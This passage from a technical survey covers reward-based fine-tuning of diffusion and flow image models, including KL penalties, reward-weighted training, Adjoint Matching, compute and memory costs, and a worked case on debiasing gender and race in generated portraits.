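|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | GenEval 0.63, text 0.59, PickScore 21.72 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval checker | No | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval checker | Yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Accuracy of written text | No | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Accuracy of written text | Yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
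| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

For the first two rewards, the penalty barely reduced task performance and prevented a large loss of quality, though the model took longer to reach the same reward. With PickScore and no penalty, the model converged on a single style, and different starting noises gave nearly identical pictures. Its scores in the table all look good anyway, because none of them measures variety.

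Liu and colleagues report that the penalty is not equivalent to stopping early, and that reward hacking still occurred for some prompts.

A penalty of fixed strength also keeps training from fully reaching its target. Thorkelsdottir and Banerjee (2026), in *Gradual Fine-Tuning for Flow Matching Models*, study the case where the developer has examples of the desired output instead of a reward. They prove that, with a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best velocity is a weighted average of the target's and the original model's:

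$$v^* = \frac{1}{1+\beta}\,v_{\text{target}} + \frac{\beta}{1+\beta}\,v_{\text{base}}$$

At $\beta = 0.25$, a fifth of the original velocity remains. They therefore start with a strong penalty and reduce it toward zero, which they found made training more stable.

### Reward-weighted training

*Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) points out that when each batch is used for only one update, DDPO's update is the same as raising the log-probability of every sampled step in proportion to its advantage. For Gaussian steps, this means regressing the network's mean toward the noisy state $x_{t-1}$ that the sampler drew. Much of the variance comes from the noise in that target.

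Reward-weighted training uses a different target. The developer keeps only the finished pictures, adds new noise to them at random levels, and runs the ordinary denoising loss with a weight for each picture:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,w(x_0)\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2\Big], \qquad w(x_0)\propto e^{\beta r(x_0)}$$

In this formula, $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward counts. A simpler version gives a weight of 1 to pictures whose reward is above a threshold and 0 to the rest, and it worked about as well in Black and colleagues' experiments. Because the loss uses the forward noising process, training does not require storing the sampling chain or computing the probability of any step, and a fast deterministic sampler can make the pictures.

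The method has two theoretical weaknesses. Black and colleagues note that the denoising loss is only a bound on an image's log-probability, so the weighted loss optimizes the average reward very approximately. Fan and colleagues add that supervised training can only encourage a model to imitate good examples from its dataset, all of which the original model produced.

Suppose 10% of a model's beach pictures are clothed and the rest are nude. Clothed pictures get a reward of 0, nude ones get −1, and $\beta = 2$. Clothed pictures then count 7.4 times as much as nude ones in training. If the model learned the weighted distribution perfectly, the clothed share would rise to 45%. Stopping after this round makes the method offline. Generating new pictures from the updated model and repeating the procedure makes it online, and under the same assumption the share would rise to 86% after the second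 round and 98% after the third. If the first batch contains no clothed pictures, all the weights are equal and the model only learns to reproduce its existing outputs.

The online version also has no natural stopping point. Three rounds with $\beta = 2$ lead toward the same distribution as one round with $\beta = 6$, and further rounds concentrate the model on the highest-scoring outputs. Fan and colleagues tried two safeguards in the offline setting: adding a constant to every reward, which makes the weights more equal, and penalizing differences between the predictions of the new and original networks. The penalty preserved image quality better than the constant did.

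Policy gradients outperformed supervised, reward-weighted training in early comparisons. In Black and colleagues' main test, DDPO beat repeated rounds of reward-weighted training on all three rewards when both methods used the same number of scored pictures. Fan and colleagues compared a policy gradient with supervised training, giving each method 20,000 pictures for each of four prompts. The policy gradient reached higher rewards, and eight raters preferred its pictures for both quality and match to the prompt. The supervised model often produced over-saturated colors. Flow-GRPO also beat reward-weighted regression, including an online version, by a large margin. In each case, the group that developed the policy-gradient method ran the comparison.

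DiffusionNFT (negative-aware fine-tuning) is a newer online method that trains on the forward noising process. It imitates the best samples and also uses low-scoring pictures as examples to move away from. It still depends on the model producing both good and bad pictures for a prompt. *Reward Score Matching* interprets it as a form of reward-weighted regression.

### Adjoint Matching

Most of these methods try to raise the average reward and use a penalty to limit the damage. Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, instead specify in advance which distribution the trained model should produce:

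$$p^*(x_0) \propto p_{\text{base}}(x_0)\,e^{r(x_0)}$$

A picture becomes more likely if it scores well, but a picture that the base model would almost never produce stays rare unless its reward is very high. This preserves variety and makes it harder to exploit the classifier with strange images, but it also means that unsafe pictures never disappear completely. Suppose nine in ten of the base model's beach pictures are nude, and the reward is −1 for those and 0 for the others. In the target distribution, 77% are still nude, because a reward difference of 1 changes the odds only by a factor of $e$, about 2.7. To bring the rate down to 0.1%, the developer would have to multiply the reward by about 9.

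Maximizing the reward with an ordinary KL penalty does not generally produce this distribution. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues trace this bias to the starting noise, whose distribution training cannot change. Suppose half of all starting noises lead to a clothed picture 90% of the time, the other half lead to one 10% of the time, and a nude picture has a reward of −2.

| | First half of the noises | Second half | All pictures |
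|---|---|---|---|
| Clothed, original model | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Clothed, reward with KL penalty | 99% | 45% | 72% |
| Clothed, intended distribution | – | – | 88% |

The penalized model correctly reweights outcomes within each half of the starting noises, but it cannot draw fewer noises from the bad half. With a deterministic sampler, each noise has only one outcome, so the model has nothing to reweight.

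The solution is to train with so much fresh noise that the finished picture does not depend on the starting noise. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call this the memoryless schedule. For the flow models described here, it is

$$\eta^2 = \frac{2\sigma}{1-\sigma}$$

Under the memoryless schedule, the noise is extremely strong at the start of sampling and fades to zero at the end. Adjoint Matching proves that training has to use this schedule if the developer wants to switch to any other sampler afterwards, including a deterministic one, and still get the intended distribution. The schedule corresponds to $a \approx 1.41$ in Flow-GRPO's formula. Flow-GRPO sets $a = 0.7$, which adds only a quarter as much noise variance, so its penalized objective keeps some of the bias that the memoryless schedule removes.

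One update of Adjoint Matching works as follows:

1. The current model generates pictures with memoryless noise. The software keeps the intermediate states but records nothing for differentiation.
2. The software computes the reward's gradient at each finished picture, $q_0 = \nabla r(x_0)$.
3. It carries this signal back along the stored states with $q_t = q_{t-1}J_t^{\text{base}}$. The Jacobians belong to the frozen original model, and the software treats the results as constants.
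4. At every step, the trainable network learns to match a fixed target:

$$v_\theta(x_t) \;\to\; v_{\text{base}}(x_t) - \frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}\,q_t$$

The velocity points toward noise and the sampler moves against it, so subtracting $q_t$ steers the picture toward a higher reward. Regression on all the steps then needs no gradient between steps.

The frozen Jacobians are a deliberate simplification. The exact backward signal would use the model in training and include the penalty's own derivatives. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues show that the extra terms average to zero once the model reaches the optimum, so they omit them from the start. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) describes the result as a surrogate that has the same optimum but generally isn't the true gradient along the path before the model reaches that optimum.

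In the full chain, training makes the model's own derivatives grow through a feedback loop. Freezing the Jacobians breaks this loop but does not shrink Jacobians that were already large. In the scalar chain with a factor of 1.1 per step, the signal would still be about 107 times larger when it reached the first step.

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues report that Adjoint Matching improved on existing methods in realism, consistency with the prompt and scores from preference models not used in training, while the images stayed varied. The published algorithm updates a copy of the original velocity network, so full fine-tuning and LoRA would both work. This contradicts Thorkelsdottir and Banerjee's objection that Adjoint Matching trains a separate control field, which would rule out both.

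### One formula for the families

*Reward Score Matching* shows that most of these methods, along with several from earlier sections, minimize the same kind of loss. It works with the score function $s$, the direction in which a noisy picture becomes more probable. (This is unrelated to the score that a classifier gives.) A velocity or noise prediction converts directly into it. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[C_1\Big(\big\lVert s_\theta - (s_{\text{base}} + \gamma\,\hat\Psi_t)\big\rVert^2 + C_2\,\lVert s_\theta - s_{\text{old}}\rVert^2\Big)\Big]$$

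The first part trains the network to match the original model plus a guidance term $\hat\Psi_t$, which points from the current noisy state toward higher eventual reward. The second part limits how far an update moves the model from its previous version. The coefficients $C_1$, $C_2$ and $\gamma$ can differ from step to step. The ideal guidance would average over every image that could still develop from the current state. That average is impossible to compute for a real image model, so the methods differ mainly in how they estimate it.

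| Method | What it takes from the reward | How that reaches step t |
|---|---|---|
| ReFL | Gradient at a one-step estimate | Unchanged, apart from scale |
| VGG-Flow | Gradient at a one-step estimate | Through the estimate's Jacobian |
| Residual ∇-DB | Gradient at an estimate made one step later | Through that estimate's Jacobian |
| DRaFT-K | Gradient at the finished picture | Through the later steps, for the last K steps only |
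| Adjoint Matching | Gradient at the finished picture | Through the frozen original model |
| DDPO, DPOK, Flow-GRPO | Score of the finished picture | Multiplied by the noise drawn at step t |

VGG-Flow regresses the network's velocity toward a reward-guided target. Residual ∇-DB comes from research on GFlowNets, which also produced the trajectory-balance losses used in some concept-erasure methods. Both VGG-Flow and Residual ∇-DB train a small extra network to correct errors in the one-step estimate, but *Reward Score Matching* found that these corrections were negligible in practice.

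Gradients taken at a one-step estimate of the final picture vary little from sample to sample, but they are badly biased at early steps, where that estimate is poor. Policy gradients are unbiased but become noisier toward the late steps. Existing methods give less weight to the steps where their own gradient estimate is worst.

*Reward Score Matching* then changed three of the one-step methods, including VGG-Flow and Residual ∇-DB. It replaced the gradient at the estimate with the gradient at the finished picture and gave the early steps more weight instead of less. The reward rose substantially faster on both SD3.5-M and Stable Diffusion 1.5, at a similar distance from the original model. The training reward was HPSv2.1 on GenEval prompts, which test composition as well as appearance.

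Because both changes were made together, this comparison does not show that the finished picture accounts for all of the improvement. Wang and colleagues' modified ReFL supports that part of the explanation, since it changed only the picture that the reward model scored, and all five scores rose. Neither version uses the exact gradient. Like the sum of direct effects, the redesigned methods use $\nabla r(x_0)$ at every step without carrying it back through the chain.

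### Giving each step its own credit

An ordinary policy gradient gives all 50 steps the same reward, regardless of which ones caused the result. To estimate what a single step contributed, the sampler can branch the chain there. It draws several versions of that step from the same state, finishes each picture, and compares the rewards. TempFlow-GRPO and Branch-GRPO use branching, which reduces the noise in the estimate but requires more pictures.

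The best place to use those pictures depends on the reward. For an aesthetic score, *Reward Score Matching* improved on TempFlow-GRPO by moving branches to late steps, where the estimate is noisiest. It excluded the last step, which was too noisy to justify the compute. For GenEval, moving branches to early steps worked better because those steps determine which objects appear. That version reached a GenEval score of 0.97 with about a fifth of TempFlow-GRPO's training compute, although the compute comparison relies on figures from TempFlow-GRPO's paper.

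In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) give different parts of the chain different rewards. Their method, SGPO, finds the boundaries between three stages by tracking the noise level and how well a one-step estimate matches the prompt.

- In the early stage, the reward is the distance from the starting noise, which encourages the model to leave the noisy region quickly.
- In the middle stage, it is the final reward plus a bonus for large changes between successive estimates, as long as these improve the match to the prompt.
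- In the late stage, it is a penalty for departing from the original model's picture.

To test for reward hacking, Yan and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with each method until its aesthetic score was about 6.0, then compared the methods on other measures. LPIPS measures differences between pictures, so higher means more variety. NIQE measures unnatural image statistics, so lower is better.

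| Method | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | LPIPS | NIQE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.51 | 0.916 | 0.646 | 4.13 |
| DDPO | 6.00 | 0.897 | 0.601 | 6.97 |
| DPOK | 5.96 | 0.793 | 0.643 | 4.80 |
| SGPO | 5.97 | 0.998 | 0.653 | 4.27 |

Comparing the methods at the same training reward is fairer than comparing them after equal training. SGPO kept the variety and naturalness of the original model at nearly the same aesthetic score. In a separate experiment, it cut the time to reach a PickScore of 22.2 from 10.41 hours to 6.59. A version with the exploration bonus at every step took 8.02 hours, so part of that gain did not depend on the stages.

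SGPO withholds the final reward from the early steps, on the grounds that the picture is still too unformed to show which action helped. The GenEval result with branching suggests that the final reward is useful there. The two are consistent if early steps matter but a single sample per state is too noisy to train them. Branching would then be the better remedy. Nudity depends heavily on the early steps, so a developer should be cautious about leaving those steps without a safety signal. The stage rewards also create their own incentives, since a model could, for example, produce extreme contrast to increase the image's distance from the starting noise.

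### Speed compared with direct gradients

In 2023, Clark and colleagues reported that DRaFT improved an aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO. A large gap is plausible for a smooth, differentiable reward, because a reward gradient gives a separate direction for each of the 16,384 numbers in the latent, whereas a policy gradient uses a single score for the whole image. But the comparison used the original DDPO, and shorter training chains and branching have since reduced the compute needed for policy gradients several-fold.

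The more recent evidence is less direct. *Reward Score Matching* compared reward gradients with policy gradients on a two-dimensional problem with a known answer. At the same depth of lookahead, the error of reward gradients generally fell faster as the number of samples grew. With few samples, a policy gradient that scored an early estimate of each final sample could be more accurate than one that scored the finished sample, because the lower noise outweighed the added bias. The reward gradients in this test used the exact chain of Jacobians, which is easy to compute in two dimensions but hard in an image model. The paper's image experiments compared each redesigned method with a baseline of the same type.

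GenEval results show why the choice of method depends on more than speed. Flow-GRPO gained 32 points by training on the benchmark's checker, while the best direct-gradient method in Wang and colleagues' comparison gained about 7 by training on HPSv2.1. The models, prompts and amounts of training differ, so we can't rank the methods from these numbers. But the checker applies hard rules to detected objects, and gradients cannot pass through those rules without a differentiable substitute. A developer who trusts human judgments of nudity more than any classifier must likewise choose between a slower method that trains on those judgments and a faster one that trains on an approximation of them.

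## Counting compute and memory, and choosing a method

The speed of a method depends on how much compute each picture takes and how many pictures training needs. A developer can estimate both before training starts.

### The cost of one picture

One forward call of the generator counts as 1 unit of compute. The backward pass through that call takes about 2 units, because it computes one gradient for each layer's inputs and another for its weights. The table applies these counts to one image generated in $T = 50$ steps, where $K$ is the number of steps the gradient is backpropagated through.

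| Method | Sampling | Re-running steps | Backward | Total | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full chain with checkpointing | 50 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 4T |
| Last step only | 50 | 0 | 2 | 52 | T + 2 |
| Last five steps | 50 | 0 | 10 | 60 | T + 2K |
| Five selected steps, re-run on a cached rollout | 50 | 5 | 10 | 65 | T + 3K |
| Policy gradient over all steps | 50 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 4T |

Truncation reduces the compute for the backward pass, but the sampler still has to generate the whole image, so the total never falls below 50 forward passes. Backpropagating through the last five steps instead of only the last one adds just 15% to the total, so compute is a weak reason to prefer $K=1$ to $K=5$.

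A policy gradient usually runs every step twice, once to sample and once to record the step for differentiation. *LeanGRPO* (2026) avoids the second run by recording each step during sampling, which would lower the total from 200 to 150.

Reward-weighted training adds noise to a finished picture and trains on one denoising call, so by the same count it uses the compute of about 53 forward passes. Adjoint Matching uses about 300 if it trains on every step: 50 for sampling, 100 to carry the signal back through the frozen model, and 150 for the regression.

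A LoRA adapter reduces the compute needed for the backward pass, because there is no need to calculate gradients for the frozen weights. If each backward call takes about 1 unit of compute, backpropagating through the full chain takes 150 units, and backpropagating through only the last step takes 51.

Classifier-free guidance doubles every figure in the table because each step runs the network with and without the prompt. Wang and colleagues apply a stop-gradient to the run without the prompt, which would lower the figure for the last five steps from 120 to 110 but drops part of the gradient. Models distilled to include guidance need only one run per step.

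The reward model and the decoder add compute for each picture. If scoring takes $R$ units, a policy gradient uses $R$ and a direct gradient uses about $2R$, because it also passes backward through the frozen scorer. The added compute can be substantial. In *Diffusion-DRF*, for example, the scorer has 7 billion parameters and the video generator has 1.3 billion.

### The number of pictures

A direct gradient needs only one picture per prompt, while group-based policy gradients need several to compare. *Curriculum Group Policy Optimization* (2026), which builds on Flow-GRPO, uses 24 pictures per prompt and 10 sampling steps during training. Each picture takes 40 units of compute, so one prompt takes 960. With 50 steps, a prompt would take 4,800 units, compared with 52 for a direct gradient on one picture trained on its last step.

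Shorter sampling chains suit some methods better than others. Liang and colleagues warn that too few steps produce blurry pictures, which make the reward model's scores unreliable. Flow-GRPO still trained well on 10-step pictures. One likely reason is that it only compares pictures within a group, and all of those are equally rough.

Direct-gradient and policy-gradient methods differ less in compute per training run than in compute per prompt. Wang and colleagues trained FLUX models with direct gradients for 300 updates of 64 pictures each, or 19,200 pictures. With 25 sampling steps and three active steps, each picture takes 34 units of compute, so the run takes about 650,000 units before guidance and scoring. *Flow-DPPO* (2026), a policy-gradient method, uses 64 groups of 16 pictures per epoch. At 10 steps per picture, 16 epochs would use about as much compute as the direct-gradient run.

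The documentation for AlignProp (Prabhudesai et al.) describes it as 25 times more efficient than DDPO. With a random backward length averaging 25 steps, AlignProp uses about 125 units of compute per picture, compared with 200 for DDPO. That is only a 1.6-fold difference, so most of the advantage must come from needing fewer pictures.

### What takes up memory

| Memory grows with | Examples |
|---|---|
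| All sampling steps | Activations of the full chain without checkpointing; the stored latents, which are small |
| Active steps only | Activations of the last K steps; selected steps or leaps held in one computation |
| Neither | Weights, optimizer state, decoder and reward model; a policy gradient that handles one step at a time |

Saving compute can require more memory. The version of *LeanGRPO* that keeps the record of each sampled step uses more memory with each step it trains. In one setting, it ran out of memory at the sixth step. In another, the growth did not raise the overall peak, because the optimizer's peak was higher.

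Backpropagating through the reward model and decoder can use as much memory as differentiating through extra steps. The monograph *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this may need too much memory for video, even when the reward model scores only some of the frames. *Diffusion-DRF* fits the computation on 80 GB GPUs by using a lighter decoder and scoring only 10 of each video's 49 frames. Differentiating through four steps instead of one added 19 GB. Scoring 10 frames instead of two added 13 GB, and using the original decoder would have added 18 GB.

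Memory in that experiment grew by about 6 GB per active step, although the software used gradient checkpointing. Simple accounting predicts almost no growth with checkpointing. A developer should therefore measure peak memory at two values of $K$ before planning a longer backward pass.

### Measured times and GPU-hours

The *Diffusion-DRF* experiments also provide a check on the compute estimates. With 25 sampling steps, four active steps and checkpointing, the estimate is 37 units per video, compared with 100 for a policy gradient over all steps, a ratio of 2.7. On the same 16 GPUs, an update took 23.7 seconds with *Diffusion-DRF* and 75 seconds with Flow-GRPO, a ratio of 3.2. The two ratios are close partly by luck, because the estimate leaves out the scorer and the number of videos per update.

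The comparison changes when we count total compute, because the methods reached their best checkpoints at different times. The researchers also used direct gradients to train on VideoAlign, a learned video reward.

| Method | Seconds per update | Updates to best checkpoint | GPU-hours | VBench-2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | – | 52.99 |
| VideoAlign reward | 22.5 | 500 | 50 | 53.55 |
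| Flow-GRPO | 75.0 | 500 | 167 | 50.64 |
| *Diffusion-DRF* | 23.7 | 1,500 | 158 | 55.38 |

*Diffusion-DRF* used almost as much total compute as Flow-GRPO because it kept improving for three times as many updates. A reward that stays useful for longer can therefore increase the total compute used in training.

*Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) compares methods on SD3.5 Medium. Its own method, StitchVM, trains a value model to predict the final reward from a noisy latent, so sampling can stop early.

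| Method | GPU-hours | HPSv2 | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last step only | 128.1 | 0.308 | 0.53 |
| Last three steps | 128.0 | 0.329 | 0.66 |
| Flow-GRPO-Fast | 122.2 | 0.348 | 0.65 |
| Last step with StitchVM | 94.8 | 0.348 | 0.69 |
| Last three steps with StitchVM | 100.3 | 0.347 | 0.71 |

One step and three steps used nearly the same amount of compute, which fits the cost model, although a fixed compute budget could also explain it. Stopping the sampler early reduced compute by 22 to 26%, because sampling accounts for most of the compute in a truncated method. The comparison also suggests that direct gradients are not always more efficient, since Flow-GRPO-Fast reached a higher HPSv2 score than plain truncation with slightly less compute.

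Liang and colleagues got the opposite ranking with LeapAlign, a method whose gradients reach early steps. After the same number of updates on FLUX.1-dev, with HPSv2.1 as the reward, LeapAlign scored 0.742 on GenEval and MixGRPO, the best policy-gradient method they tested, scored 0.723. The two comparisons suggest that direct gradients can compete on current models, but training only the last step may lose much of their advantage.

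Published speedups are hard to compare because they use different units. Nahim and colleagues list 5,600 training steps for Flow-GRPO to reach 0.95 on GenEval and 3,800 for TempFlow-GRPO to reach 0.97, but a training step takes a different amount of compute in each method. *FlowAWR* (2026) needs 1.59 GPU-hours per round of sampling and training, compared with 3.14 for TempFlow-GRPO, about a tenth of which goes to computing rewards.

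Measured compute also depends on the code. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) found large overheads in Flow-GRPO's official implementation, so it added estimates without them. *WTF?!* (2026), which fine-tunes models that jump directly between noise levels, cautions that GPU-hours measured to different endpoints are not comparable. The most useful comparison fixes a held-out score and counts the GPU-hours each method takes to reach it.

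### Choosing a method

Almost all the evidence for these choices comes from experiments with preference, quality and composition rewards, so a safety objective needs a small trial before a large run.

1. Is the reward differentiable? If so, direct gradients are a reasonable start. Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *FewStepRL*, compared seven methods on few-step image and video models and found reward gradients the most effective wherever they were affordable. For other rewards, methods like DiffusionNFT generally reached high scores in relatively few updates. Human verdicts are also practical on a small scale. In *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, one person compared 3,200 pairs of pictures in about four hours while the model trained on the answers. Before choosing a method that uses only scores, the developer should check how often the original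 model produces acceptable pictures.

2. Does the unwanted property appear early or late in sampling? For texture or color, the last one to five steps are a sensible choice. For nudity, the number of people or their positions, selected steps from the whole chain cost only slightly more and can reach the early steps. An exact gradient between steps may not be worth its cost. *WTF?!* compared a gradient that includes the Jacobian with one that passes the reward's gradient back unchanged. After equal numbers of updates, the unchanged gradient gave higher HPSv2 scores and more varied pictures.

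3. How reliable is the scorer? A developer can test this before training by adding a known defect to a picture and checking where the reward's gradient is large. In *Diffusion-DRF*, artificial defects covered about 10% of each video and received 25% of the gradient when the scorer had to explain its answers. With yes-or-no answers alone, they received about 13%. For the beach picture, the gradient should fall mainly on the figure rather than the sand. If the scorer fails such a test, the developer can improve it, combine it with a different one, or train on human verdicts.

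4. How many steps does the sampler take? At four steps, the full chain with checkpointing costs 16 units and the last step costs 6, so the full chain is worth trying. At 25 or 50 steps, a few selected steps are a better start. Few-step models also need training objectives designed for them, because many predict an average velocity over a long interval. Lin and colleagues applied three ordinary objectives to such a model without changes, and each gave a lower best score on the GenEval2 benchmark than its adapted version.

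5. What hardware is available? The AlignProp documentation recommends one A100 GPU for Stable Diffusion and suggests $K=1$ when memory is short. Wang and colleagues used eight H20 GPUs for SD3.5-M and 16 for the FLUX models, where they trained all the generator's weights. If memory runs out, the decoder is a good place to save. The lighter decoder in *Diffusion-DRF* saved 18 GB with no measurable loss. Cutting $K$ from four to one saved about as much but lost nearly all of the improvement. Cutting the scorer's input from 10 frames to two saved only 13 GB and lowered the score to 50.83, below the original model.

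For the beach example, with a differentiable nudity classifier, a 50-step model and a few large GPUs, these choices lead to selecting three to five steps spread over the chain and scoring the finished picture with the classifier. A run that selects only the last step, with the same number of pictures, would show whether the early steps make a difference, and would use about 20% less compute than selecting five steps.

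### Warning signs during training

The training reward alone can't reveal most failures. A developer should also record the following:

- The gradient's size at each step, before clipping. If it grows sharply toward the early steps, a shorter backward pass or a stop-gradient on the network's inputs can restore the balance. If the gradient grows at every step at once, a lower learning rate is the simpler response.
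- The share of policy updates that clipping cancels at each step. If clipping cancels most of them at one step, that step's compute is better spent elsewhere, as *Reward Score Matching* found for the last step.
- The distance between the predicted and the real finished picture, for methods such as LeapAlign. If it spikes, shorter leaps may help.
- Held-out scores. If they fall while the training reward rises, the developer should return to an earlier checkpoint and then change the reward, cap it, or strengthen the penalty for leaving the original model.
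- Variety among pictures made from the same prompt with different starting noise. If it shrinks, the developer should stop early, strengthen the penalty or add a reward for matching the prompt.
- Layout before and after training, using the same starting noise. Liang and colleagues saw that late-step methods left layouts close to the original. If the objective concerns content and the layouts barely move, the active set should include earlier steps.

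Held-out scores can fall quickly during training. In *Diffusion-DRF*, training on PickScore soon dropped the video model's VBench-2.0 score far below its original value, while training on VideoAlign helped at first and then gradually hurt. Even the paper's own method collapsed after about 3,000 updates. A version with longer explanations fell from 54.85 at 2,000 updates to 51.89 at 3,000, so a developer who evaluated only the final model would have missed the earlier improvement.

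Those experiments also support changing the reward when held-out scores fall. Training on only one kind of question (prompt matching, visual quality or physical plausibility) lowered the model's overall score. Training on any two kinds raised it, and training on all three raised it most. A nudity classifier also checks only one thing, so the model could satisfy it by generating an empty beach. Adding a check that the woman is still in the picture would prevent this.

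A model can lose variety without its quality scores falling. Training on PickScore cut the video model's diversity score from 58.6 to 29.5, yet its score for realistic people rose slightly, from 80.7 to 81.9. A developer who looked only at individual videos could have wrongly concluded that training had improved the model.

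## Worked case: balancing gender and race in generated portraits

A model can produce good portraits and still draw nearly every doctor as a man. This bias is visible only across many pictures, so a fixed score for each picture cannot express the goal. Shen and colleagues faced this problem when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 to balance gender and race. They also found that the exact gradient did not train the model.

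### Giving each portrait a target

Their distributional alignment loss converts a target distribution, such as half women and half men, into a label for each picture. The model generates a batch of portraits from one prompt, and a classifier estimates the gender in each. The software then:

1. draws as many random targets from the chosen distribution as there are portraits;
2. assigns the targets to portraits by optimal transport, which here means the assignment that requires the smallest total change in the classifier's probabilities;
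3. averages over all possible draws and gives each portrait its most likely target;
4. trains only on portraits whose target has a probability of at least 80%.

Suppose the model draws six doctors, and the classifier gives them these probabilities of being female:

| Portrait | Probability of female | Chance of a female target | Assigned target | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 98% | Female | 0.05 |
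| 2 | 0.45 | 89% | Female | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 66% | Female | None (below 80%) |
| 4 | 0.10 | 34% | Male | None (below 80%) |
| 5 | 0.05 | 11% | Male | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 2% | Male | 0.02 |

Six coin flips set the number of female targets, which go to the portraits with the highest female probabilities. Portrait 2 therefore gets a female target whenever the flips produce at least two, which happens in 57 of 64 cases. The loss is the negative log of the probability the classifier assigns to the target class. Portrait 2 contributes 87% of the total loss, so the update mainly makes that doctor look more like a woman.

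The 80% threshold allows for chance variation. A strict quota would push every batch of six toward three women, even though six fair coin flips give exactly three heads only 31% of the time. With the threshold, the loss is almost zero when a batch has two to four clearly female portraits. In the real gender experiment, which uses 24 portraits per batch, the same calculation leaves out the middle four portraits.

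The assigned targets act as constants in the gradient.

### Keeping the rest of the picture

The alignment loss alone would allow any change that shifts the classifier's predictions, so Shen and colleagues add an image loss and a face loss, each with its own weight.

The image loss compares the generated picture with one that the frozen original model generates from the same starting noise. It measures how much the two differ according to CLIP and DINO, an image model trained without captions. The face loss compares the generated face with the most similar face in a collection of real photographs.

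The weight of the image loss depends on whether the portrait needs to change. In the gender experiment, the weight is 8 if the original picture already has the target gender. Otherwise it is 1.6 outside the face and 0.32 on the face. For example, if the original model drew portraits 2, 5 and 6 as men and only portrait 2 has a female target, portrait 2's face can change with little penalty, while portraits 5 and 6 are kept close to the originals.

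### Why the exact gradient failed

Shen and colleagues first tried the exact gradient on an easier task. They trained a few soft tokens (adjustable vectors placed in front of the prompt) to make the model reproduce one fixed image. After 1,000 iterations the loss had not fallen.

To find the cause, they wrote the gradient of the finished latent as

$$\frac{dx_0}{d\theta} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t\,B_t\,\frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\partial\theta}$$

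$$A_t = \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}, \qquad B_t = \prod_{s=1}^{t-1}\left(I - \frac{\beta_s}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_s}}\,\frac{\partial\epsilon_\theta(x_s,s)}{\partial x_s}\right)$$

Here $\beta_t$ is the variance of the noise that the forward process adds at step $t$, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the share of the original image's variance that remains by then. The number $A_t$ is the weight of the noise prediction at step $t$ in the finished latent. The matrix $B_t$ is a product that captures how all later steps respond, and it has the most factors at the start of sampling.

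They then measured the size of each term, using random numbers in place of the loss's gradient. Both the size and the variance exploded toward the earliest steps when $B_t$ was included, but not when it was left out.

Their remedy, adjusted direct fine-tuning, sets $B_t$ to the identity matrix and $A_t$ to 1:

$$\left(\frac{dx_0}{d\theta}\right)_{\text{adjusted}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\partial\theta}$$

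The code removes $B_t$ with a stop-gradient on the network's input, then multiplies the gradient at each network output by a constant proportional to $1/A_t$. On the fixed-image task, removing $B_t$ alone made the loss fall, and setting $A_t$ to 1 as well made training steadier.

This is the sum of direct effects with every step weighted equally. It omits how later steps respond to earlier ones, which $B_t$ captures, and how much each step contributes to the picture, which $A_t$ captures. Omitting $A_t$ can reverse the gradient even when the steps do not interact. Suppose an early step has $A = 3$ and a late step has $A = 1$, and raising $\theta$ changes their noise predictions by $+1$ and $-2$. The sum weighted by $A$ is $-(3 - 2) = -1$, while the adjusted sum is $-(1 - 2) = +1$.

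Shen and colleagues note that reweighting steps is known to speed up diffusion training, but that precedent is only partly relevant. In ordinary diffusion training, every step has its own target, so a sufficiently flexible network can meet all of them under any positive weights. Here all the steps share one loss, and the weights determine which steps prevail when they conflict.

*ADT* (2025), which trains diffusion models against a network that evaluates their outputs, supports part of the change. It argues that DRTune's stop-gradient still leaves a scale factor that explodes at early steps, and it removes that factor with a second stop-gradient.

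The exact gradient may not fail as generally as the experiment suggests. Clark and colleagues also differentiated the full chain of a Stable Diffusion model, with gradient clipping, and got a modest improvement. Shen and colleagues compared the exact gradient only with their two adjusted versions, so their experiment does not show whether differentiating only the last few steps would have balanced the portraits equally well.

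### Results on new occupations and prompts

The main experiments trained a LoRA adapter on the text encoder, using about 20 sampling steps and prompts of the form "a photo of the face of a {occupation}, a person". The prompts covered 1,000 occupations in training and 50 others in testing. Separately trained classifiers labeled the test pictures.

The bias score is the difference between two groups' shares of the pictures, averaged over all pairs of groups. For two genders it runs from 0 to 1. For the study's four racial groups its maximum is 0.5, so the original model's score of 0.42 is close to the worst possible.

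| Method | What it changes | Gender bias, trained for gender | Gender bias, trained for both | Race bias, trained for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| debiasVL | Text embeddings | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| Unified Concept Editing | Attention weights | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Ethical Intervention | Wording of the prompt | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Concept Algebra | Noise predictions | 0.47 | – | – |
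| Shen and colleagues | Text encoder, by fine-tuning | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

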